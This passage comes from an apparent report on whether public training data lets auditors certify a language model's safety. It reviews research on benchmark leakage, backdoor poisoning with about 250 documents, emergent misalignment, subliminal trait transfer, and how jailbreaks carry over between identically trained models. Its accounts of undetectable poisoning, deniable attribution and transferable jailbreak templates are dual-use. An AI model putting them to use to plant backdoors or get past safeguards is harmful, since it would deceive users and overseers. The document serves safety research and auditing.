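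For Olmo 3, Ai2 wrote a program called decon to find and remove such material. It takes short runs of words at regular intervals from each training document and checks whether any also occur in a test. When it finds a match, it examines the neighbouring words on both sides and counts how many more runs match. If the count exceeds a threshold, it removes the document. Because the program checks only a sample of each document at first, it can process a large collection quickly.

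The first version of the program failed to remove questions from SQuAD, a reading test, because of a data preparation error. It also worked badly on DROP, a test that asks short questions about a long passage. Ai2 corrected this by comparing questions, answers and passages separately. For multiple-choice tests, it began matching the full text of the answers, because a letter such as B matches almost anything. The developers set the threshold by reading many examples of what the program caught and missed.

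A certifier would also want to measure how often the program fails. They could add known test questions, some of them reworded, to a copy of the data and count how many the program misses. Anyone can run this experiment if the data and code are public.

Ai2 used decon on the data for midtraining and for the later stage that teaches the model to handle long documents, reasoning that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. It did not use decon on the much larger pretraining collection. Ai2 found complete test and validation sets in the midtraining data. Many came from existing public datasets such as Flan, whose makers had built training examples by placing test material into templates. Ai2 removed more than 60,000 training examples from DROP alone.

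Ai2 then measured the effect of the leaks by training once on 100 billion tokens of the cleaned data and once on a matching set that still contained the leaked questions. The leaks had inflated the scores on some tests, including DROP and SQuAD. On a set of hard programming problems, the model scored close to zero with or without the leaked questions. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it when trained on the cleaned data. The developers of Marin had seen the same thing in their own model and thought the leaked questions were in a different format from the test's.

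Even the inflated scores are hard to interpret, because Ai2 removed each test's practice questions along with its final questions. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate practice material. The experiment gives auditors good reason to distrust a score when the test appears in the training data, but it doesn't show how much the leak changed the score, or even whether it raised or lowered it.

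### Random rewards as a test for leaks

Ai2 also tested for leaks without searching the data. It ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems but gave out rewards at random, so the model got no information about which answers were correct. Earlier researchers had found that some models improved even with random rewards, and one explanation was that the training brought out memorised answers.

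Olmo 3's scores on the tests stayed flat or fell, and Ai2 took this as evidence that it had removed the leaked questions.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that the explanation behind this test is incomplete. They gave random rewards to checkpoints of the earlier model OLMo 2 on synthetic arithmetic problems that they had generated, so leaks are unlikely to explain any gains. One checkpoint from early in midtraining started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points. Four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Olmo 3 checkpoints from later in midtraining also made large gains.

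In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The researchers think that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but does not reliably use, and that a reminder of the task is enough to trigger this. They concede that the model may only be learning a more reliable way to produce its answers.

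A gain under random rewards is therefore not proof of a leak, and the absence of a gain is not strong evidence against one, because the results vary so much. Across 12 midtraining checkpoints of OLMo 2, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. A model could have memorised some questions and still show no improvement in a particular run. Ai2's result agrees with its search of the data, but the random-reward test alone would give an auditor little evidence. A search is more direct evidence, but it requires access to the training data.

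### The limit for rare items

Leaked tests and stray passwords turn up in large numbers, but a backdoor may require very few documents. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, poisoned the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably.

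If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is roughly constant, rather than a certain percentage of the training data as many researchers had assumed, a larger collection is no harder to poison, and the documents are harder to find in it. The backdoor in these experiments only made the models produce nonsense, however, and nobody has shown that the same number would be enough for more complicated behaviour or for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

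Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 10 billion, roughly the number in Dolma 3, and that auditors have a classifier that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

Real finds: 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248

False alarms: 10,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000,000

Only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is actually poisoned. The classifier correctly passes 99.9% of the harmless documents, but there are so many of them that its false alarms far outnumber the poisoned documents it catches. The next table shows how accurate it would have to be to give auditors a manageable list, if it still caught 99% of the poisoned documents.

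| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in 5 |

Reading ten million flagged documents would take one person about 240 years of full-time work, though a large paid team could finish it. A second classifier could shorten the list first. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 10,000 false alarms would remain, and about one flag in 42 would be real. In practice, two classifiers tend to misclassify the same unusual documents, so the improvement would be smaller.

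The assumption that the classifier catches 99% is harder to defend. Training a classifier, or measuring how much it catches, requires examples of what it should find, but an auditor looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, the behaviour or the kind of document that carries them. Zingg and colleagues add that an attacker can achieve the effect without the harmful text appearing word for word in the data. In theory, some backdoors are provably undetectable even for someone who can examine the whole model. A search for harmful content also can't find cases in which data with nothing harmful in it makes a model behave badly.

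Before training, a developer can delete all 10 million flagged documents without reading them, losing only 0.1% of the collection. In the example, two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the number that failed to create a backdoor reliably in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An auditor who arrives after training cannot remove the documents' effect on the weights, and has to determine whether any flagged document is actually poisoned. The classifier can therefore be useful for filtering training data even if it provides almost no evidence that a finished model is free of backdoors.

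Training data is more useful to an auditor who has a lead from outside it. Zingg and colleagues describe detectors that look for signs of poisoning in a model's answers or weights. These can be effective, though they often fail on poisoning that works without a trigger. If such a detector suggested a suspicious phrase, an auditor with an index of the training data could immediately find the documents that contain it, and perhaps the website they came from. The auditor could not trace the phrase this way if the data were secret.

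### Deterrence and careless errors

Defenders of open data can reply that imperfect inspection is still useful. Most faults in training data are accidents that nobody tried to hide, such as the keys in Common Crawl and the test questions in Flan. A developer who knows that journalists, rivals and researchers can search the collection also has a reason to clean it more carefully before release. Even a small risk of exposure might deter a dishonest developer.

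Zingg and colleagues accept that a slightly higher risk of detection might discourage some misconduct, but doubt that it does much when detection is still unlikely. Reproducible builds deter dishonest programmers because they make a mismatch easy to expose. Without them, a programmer would have much less reason to be honest, or none. Hidden poisoning in a language model is hard to expose, so publishing its training data may give users a false sense of security.

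They also note that finding a backdoor would not show who put it there. Developers collect much of their text from public websites, where anyone can post, so a developer who had planted the poisoned documents could claim to have downloaded them by accident. An auditor would struggle to disprove this, which further reduces the developer's expected penalty, even in the rare case where someone finds the documents.

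Both sides are right, but about different faults. Deterrence is plausible for material that a stranger can find in an afternoon with a good index, such as a copied test or a list of passwords. For these faults, open data gives a certifier evidence that the public cannot get for a closed model. The certifier could reasonably state that a named version of a collection contains no exact copy of certain tests, or no image matching a given list of fingerprints on a given date. The chance of discovering a backdoor is too low, and too poorly measured, to support either deterrence or a certificate. Zingg and colleagues expect that to change if someone develops a much better way to scan for poisoned data, which would make published training data far more valuable.

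## Whether training data predicts behaviour

An auditor who has searched a text collection knows what the text contains. To certify the model, the auditor also has to know what training on that text does to it. Three questions matter for safety:

- Does the model know a certain subject, such as how to make a virus more infectious?
- Does it tend to behave in a certain way, for example by flattering its users?
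- Will it ever do a certain thing, whatever the prompt?

Researchers have tried to find out whether training data predicts behaviour by changing the data and observing how the model changes. An auditor can infer a good deal from their results about what a model knows, less about how it tends to behave, and almost nothing about what it will never do.

### Removing a subject from the training text

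In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology related to biological weapons from the pretraining text and checked whether the model still learned it. They used relatively harmless material as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

O'Brien and colleagues used a filter with two steps. The first step flags documents that contain enough terms from a list. A language model extracted these terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents. This step left about 92% of the pretraining documents unflagged, and these stayed in the collection. In the second step, a classifier examines the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones. The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final training stage. The weaker version used the classifier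 in that final stage and deleted only 4.96% of its documents. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on the original text and the others on filtered text. Each model processed 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models had as much training as the unfiltered one.

The main test, WMDP-Bio, is a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models only until they could reach about 50% on it, slightly above the 46% that comes from always picking the longest answer. Because such shortcuts work, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they compared the probability the model assigned to each option without showing it the options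 together. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model on the 868 questions and no better than chance on the harder version. The filtered models showed no clear decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

The gap also remained after further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on biology text of the kind they had removed, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models still resisted learning it. That is about 0.06% as much text as in the original training run, so longer fine-tuning might succeed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not change the scores.

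This is the best evidence that data predicts something about a model. An auditor could run the same filter on a published collection, find almost no matches, and reasonably expect a model trained on it to contain little information about the subject. However, the evidence comes from tests of factual recall in small models without post-training.

The evidence from filtering also concerns only what the model has stored in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on 1,000 further questions, each written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the summary of a biology paper. The models answered well when the prompt included the summary. A certificate based on the filter would therefore not cover a product that connects the model to a search engine. The team points out that a person with the same search engine could find the papers without the model, which limits the extra danger.

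### Facts that nobody wrote down

A model can also draw conclusions that its training text never states. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example from earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if they were living in that century, even on other subjects. The models apparently drew a conclusion about their own situation from facts about the world.

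O'Brien and colleagues were similarly surprised when they tried to strengthen their filter with misinformation. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false content and added the result to the training text. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts and so better at guessing. An auditor who searched that text for correct dangerous facts would have found few and predicted the wrong change in the scores.

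### Why tendencies are harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues describe two other projects that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. The projects' researchers suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

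O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A model can learn a laboratory procedure only from the few documents that contain it, so deleting those documents keeps the model from learning it. Being rude or willing to help with harmful requests requires no particular fact, and a model could pick up either tendency from many kinds of text. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits several experiments in which a narrow set of examples changed a model's general behaviour.

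### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, an effect now called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

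The experiment had two controls. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Training on insecure code also did not produce it when the examples presented the code as educational. This second result is a serious problem for predicting behaviour by searching data, because a scan for security flaws would find them in both sets of insecure code, but only one set made the models misbehave.

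Other kinds of bad example have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models that were each fine-tuned in a single field. The researchers asked each model 168 questions from outside its field, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

The original result with insecure code does not replicate reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in 12 open-weight models, using two seeds for all but one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned in both runs, while three others did so in one run but not the other. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the version trained on insecure code scored slightly worse than the secure version in one run and slightly better in the other. Training on bad advice seems to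 cause misalignment more reliably. Paulo and colleagues tried it on models from three families and on the fully transparent Olmo 3, and every model became misaligned. An auditor who knows exactly what the fine-tuning data contains may therefore still need to test the particular model.

One explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that narrow bad examples strengthen a harmful one. Researchers study these characters through persona vectors. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as cruelty, and then to show its opposite. They average the model's activations in each case and subtract:

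v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations with its opposite)

If they then add v to the activations while the model is writing, the model shows more of the trait.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 published checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to find out when persona vectors appear. These are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits, in this case evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and the one for evil reached its full effect after roughly 12 billion tokens. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. Preference training did the most to reduce evil and sycophantic behaviour but left the underlying directions in place. The Swiss model Apertus gave similar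 results.

If other models develop in the same way, knowing that a pretraining collection contains cruel characters is little help in predicting how the finished assistant will behave. Almost any broad collection of web text contains enough villains to teach a model the role. The preference data is more informative, because preference training had the most influence on how readily the model would play that role.

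### Estimating the effect of each example

Auditors would also like to know which examples are responsible for a behaviour. Retraining a large model without each example in turn would take far too much computing, as *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes. Influence functions estimate the result instead. For a training example z and a behaviour measured by the number φ, the influence is:

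I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

θ stands for the trained weights and ℓ(z, θ) for the model's loss on the example z. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how that loss changes with each weight, and ∇φ measures how the behaviour does. The Hessian, H, measures how quickly the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights move. The formula estimates how far the weights would shift if z counted slightly more in training, then multiplies that shift by ∇φ to estimate how the behaviour would change.

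Suppose a model had only one parameter, with ∇ℓ = −2, H = 4 and ∇φ = 3. The influence would be −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. A positive influence means that giving the training example more weight would increase the behaviour, and removing the example should reduce it.

The estimate assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss and that the change is small. Neither is quite true of a language model. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

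Paulo and colleagues checked such estimates on Olmo 3. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight version on bad career advice and had another model judge its answers to 44 questions. About 45% of the answers were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, 12 times for each choice of which examples to remove, because results vary between runs.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
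|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The estimates do contain information about the examples. But all the examples were bad advice, and the model was still badly misaligned without the fifth of them that the estimates rated most important.

An auditor who counted the examples of bad advice in these datasets would also have learned little about the resulting models. Training on 5% of the examples, or about 295, could produce slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the researchers chose.

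Recognising harmful text is also a different task from predicting its effect. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the influence estimates. Yet filtering by influence worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. The estimates worked less well on models other than the one that had produced them, so an auditor would have to repeat the calculation for each model.

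### Screening data with persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2025, which uses persona vectors to screen fine-tuning data. For each training example, the method compares the activations for the example's answer with those for the answer the model would have given anyway:

score = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

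A high score means the example would move the model towards the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the method with finding examples that ordinary content filters miss. The method can also run before fine-tuning, so its scores are predictions.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on mixtures in which half the examples were harmful. The method worked well, and sometimes better than influence functions, when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour being measured. Bad medical advice and hateful opinions, for instance, are fairly similar to evil answers. The method was much less reliable when the harmful examples were flawed solutions to school mathematics problems. A simpler version, which skips the comparison with the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely on these. The method is therefore weakest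 where auditors most need help, on examples that look unrelated to the harm they cause.

Influence functions handled such cases better but had other problems. Kowal and colleagues traced an answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The standard method returned training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When they measured influence on the persona vector for evil instead of on the wording of the answer, the method returned examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

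Persona vectors were also useful on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic. The model's instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67, but its evil score also rose, from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5% of the conversations, chosen by the simpler screening method, again gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8.

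All these methods are slow, which makes them much better suited to fine-tuning data than to pretraining data. Screening 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the comparison and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. At those speeds, screening 10 billion documents, roughly the number in Dolma 3, would take the same equipment about 45 years with the comparison and about 370 years with influence functions.

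### A fault traced through public data

The strongest case for fully transparent models comes from Olmo 2. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined the stage in which Ai2 trained the model on 378,341 pairs of better and worse answers. They compared the model's answers to real user prompts before and after this stage, and matched the changes in activations with those each training pair would encourage. A program then grouped similar changes, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance what to look for.

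One group contained harmful requests that the earlier checkpoint had refused and the later one complied with. The later checkpoint was especially likely to comply if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", and usually refused without one. Standard safety tests rarely include such instructions, although ordinary users often do.

The matching training pairs had reversed labels, with the answer that complied marked as the preferred one. An automated process had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to choose the better ones. To confirm the cause, Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 pairs and retrained the model. They then measured harmful answers to 120 requests with added instructions, running each request 100 times.

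| Change to the training pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs chosen by gradients | 5.78% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs chosen by a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.61% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs chosen by matching activations | 2.86% |
| Reverse the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Reverse the labels of 30,000 pairs chosen by matching activations | 1.66% |

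Ranking all the pairs by activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. Removing every pair from the four models that contributed most of the suspect answers worked even better, reducing the rate to 1.17% at best.

The experiment required the preference data, the training code and the checkpoint from just before this stage. Xiao and Aranguri chose Olmo because they knew of no other recent, competitive model family for which all three had been released. Outsiders could not have run the experiment on a model released with weights alone.

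There are reasons to be cautious about some of the results. Reversing the labels of random pairs also reduced harmful answers considerably. The gradient method did better when it removed 12,000 pairs (3.10%) than 30,000. The published error margins cover differences between prompts but not between training runs, so some of the gaps in the table may be due to chance. The study also covers only one behaviour in one family of models.

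Xiao and Aranguri also explained the behaviour after it had appeared, which is easier than predicting it. An auditor who had read the mislabelled pairs beforehand might have expected the model to grant more harmful requests, but would have found it much harder to guess that this would depend on a word limit.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Olmo 2's faulty pairs were readable, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through text that appears unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of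 the remaining answers and asked about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts.

A student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. After training, the figure depended on the opening instruction that the researchers used in both training and testing. It was 50.4% with the standard instruction, which named the student as Qwen, and 97.9% with one that named it as ChatGPT. Searching the data for "wolf" would find nothing, and a person reading the numbers would see nothing unusual. The effect also varied more between batches of numbers from the same teacher than between repeated training runs on the same batch.

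Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It was weaker if the addition was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred, and Llama 3.1 did not show the effect. Developers who train all of a model's weights may therefore have less reason to worry.

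Early work also suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same model. This would have been reassuring for a project like Apertus, which trains its own base model but takes some of its fine-tuning text from other developers' models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports a weaker form of this condition, finding that the hidden signal depends partly on features specific to one model and so carries over less well to another.

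*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) shows that models do not strictly need a shared starting point for preferences to pass between them. Preferences passed between Pythia models that differed in starting weights, data order, or both. They also passed between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, which cannot have the same starting weights, and between small Olmo models trained on different text collections. These transfers were statistically significant but not necessarily large, and they involved small models and harmless preferences, such as favourite trees and colours.

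It may be possible to predict which traits will transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found a correlation of 0.75 between how strongly a trait's vector could steer a model and how well the trait passed to a student. For preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vectors did not steer the model and the traits did not pass to the student. But this prediction comes from experiments on the model, so an auditor who had only the numbers the student was trained on, and did not know which trait to suspect, could not make it.

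### What a model will never do

A certificate might need to state that a model will never help with a particular crime. Training data can support that statement if helping requires precise knowledge that the model lacks, as in *Deep Ignorance*, but only as long as nobody supplies that knowledge in the prompt or through further training. The model already has the knowledge it needs for most other harmful acts, such as threatening a user or obeying a request it should refuse, so its training data cannot rule them out in this way.

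An auditor would then have to show that nothing in the training could lead to the behaviour under any circumstances. Searching for harmful examples is not enough, because numbers with no visible meaning can carry a trait. Judging each example by its subject is also insufficient, because training on insecure code can affect a model's answers about other subjects. Zingg and colleagues add that a language model can produce unsafe output even if its training data contains no backdoors, because it is built to generate new text.

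A trained behaviour can also depend on very specific circumstances. In the Qwen version of the wolf experiment, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when the researchers kept the opening instruction for the test. When they removed this one routine sentence, the figure fell to 12.9%, close to where it had started. Testers who left out the instruction would probably have concluded that the training had no effect, and they would have found no reason in the training data to look again.

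## Whether models trained on the same data are equally safe

Developers retrain and update their models, so a certifier would like to know how much of a test result carries over from one model to the next. If models trained on the same data behave almost alike, the certifier could test one and certify the data recipe, meaning the text and the choices of source, filtering, deduplication and mixing that produced it. Anyone who followed the recipe could then rely on the certificate. If the models fail in different ways, each one needs its own tests.

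### Equal scores, different failures

Models trained on the same data can behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test pictures, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on damaged ones.

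Ten versions of a medical model that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well, just as a set of equations with more unknowns than equations has many solutions. Which set of weights a training run arrives at depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues advise developers to test directly for any required behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't already guarantee.

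Language models show a similar pattern. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, which gave them ten runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million weights. Average test scores were much the same across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size. To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

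κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.5. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. These were base models that had not been trained to refuse requests, so the experiment did not test whether refusals vary as much.

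### An experiment with 150 models

To test whether models trained on the same data are equally safe, researchers needed several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Ai2 had already published some for another purpose. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied whether small experiments can show which text collection will produce the best larger model. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes, 14 sizes and three seeds, and released the models with all the training text. One recipe is a filtered web collection from 2019, and others are versions of Ai2's Dolma collection without computer code or without Reddit posts. At the largest size, 1 billion weights, all three runs of each recipe ran for the full 100 billion tokens.

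Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used Ai2's published post-training data and code to teach these 75 largest base models to refuse harmful requests. They post-trained each base model twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models. They then tested every model with 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. They collected 20 responses to each prompt per model, about 9.6 million in all, and used the safety classifier WildGuard to judge which were refusals.

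For each model this gave a list of 3,212 success rates, one per jailbreak. Chang and colleagues compared two models by the correlation between their lists, which is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing by the models' reliabilities:

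corrected r = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

The reliability ρ measures how consistent a model's results are, estimated by comparing one half of its responses with the other. For one recipe, two post-trainings of the same base model had a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of around 0.944, so the correlation corrected for reliability was about 0.985.

### Which jailbreaks succeed

The table gives averages over all 25 recipes. The third column shows how often a jailbreak that succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model also did so on the other. The last column compares pairs of attack templates, which are reusable texts that an attacker can wrap around any harmful request. It shows how often the template with a success rate 10 to 20 percentage points higher on one model had the lower rate on the other.

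| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable | Template leads that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, in separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order by correlation in every recipe.

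In tests of 91 attack templates, the most effective template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. If a certifier tested one model and told the developer which template to defend against first, that advice would therefore usually be wrong for a model retrained with a new pretraining seed.

However, the most effective jailbreak prompts largely transfer between models trained on the same data. The top 10% of prompts on one model were only about 7% less successful on a model from another training run. A known jailbreak is therefore a good starting point for testing a retrained model. It is riskier to assume that a prompt will fail on the retrained model because the original refused it.

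Publishing the seed does not make a training run exactly repeatable. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same order of data. Rounding differences on the chips make such runs diverge from the first step. By the end, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds. After post-training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs of that recipe with different seeds. A recipe that specifies the seed is therefore still not exact enough to certify. With bitwise reproducible training, as in Open-1B, the original test results would still apply to a rerun.

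The pattern of successful jailbreaks can also show which pretraining run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and tried to find the other model from the same run by comparing success rates. They were right all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used just 50 random prompts. A certifier might use this to check whether a product is built on the base model its developer names, although the experiment covered only one method of post-training. The same comparison identified the data recipe of 24 models out of 50, when guessing would have identified about two, so the data does have some effect on the pattern.

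### How often jailbreaks succeed

Data has more influence on a model's overall failure rate. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in average success rates between three causes:

| Cause | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so it is not certain that the recipe matters most. Still, the figures suggest that data helps predict how often a model will fail, though it is little help in predicting which prompts it will fail on.

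A model's training recipe is only a rough guide to its failure rate. Testing one model from each of two recipes to see which recipe was safer gave the opposite result from testing all six models per recipe in 23.4% of comparisons. Estimating a recipe's average failure rate from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pretraining runs reduced the error to 1.99 points. A certificate for a recipe would therefore need several runs, and it could state only an average with a margin of error, while people who use a particular model need to know how often that model fails.

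### Variation from fine-tuning, testing and the order of data

Other experiments have found differences that arise after pretraining. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models from Meta and Mistral on two general instruction datasets from which safety-related questions had been removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Every model became substantially more harmful. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

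Some variation comes from the test itself. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent the same prompts repeatedly to unchanged models and found that 5% to 12% of the prompts were sometimes refused and sometimes answered, even on the setting meant to remove randomness. On a common setting with more randomness, the range was 12% to 24%. Errors by the automatic judge caused some of these changes. A certifier who sends each prompt only once could easily mistake this noise for a difference between two models.

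The order of the training data can matter too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took an early checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens, equal to about 1% of the amount it had already processed. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Identical preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the other.

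The safety text had this protective effect only if it came last, and the effect almost disappeared when the final portion was a much smaller share of the training. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable benefit when two runs shared the same random order of documents. The findings are compatible, because random shuffling does not collect one kind of text at the end. The experiment by Lu and colleagues means that two checkpoints with equal test results may react differently to the same update, so a certifier cannot assume that an update is safe for one because it was safe for the other.

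### How far the results extend

The work by Chang and colleagues is a preprint, and its largest models have 1 billion weights, far fewer than the largest K2 Horizon model. The extra correlation from sharing a pretraining run was 0.204 in models with 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These figures do not show whether the extra correlation would persist in a model hundreds of times larger. Testing this would be expensive because a convincing comparison needs several pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each run of a 7-billion-weight model took about 15,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

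All 150 models also share one design and one method of post-training. When the researchers replaced the safety examples for one recipe with examples from other public datasets, the gap between shared and separate runs hardly changed (from 0.175 to 0.178).

The choice of recipes probably makes data look less important than it can be. The 25 recipes derive from five families of general-purpose text, mostly filtered web pages, and several are mixtures of the same two collections. None removes a dangerous subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. The models in each comparison also received the same safety training, so the experiment measured only the effect of pretraining data, not of all the data a developer chooses.

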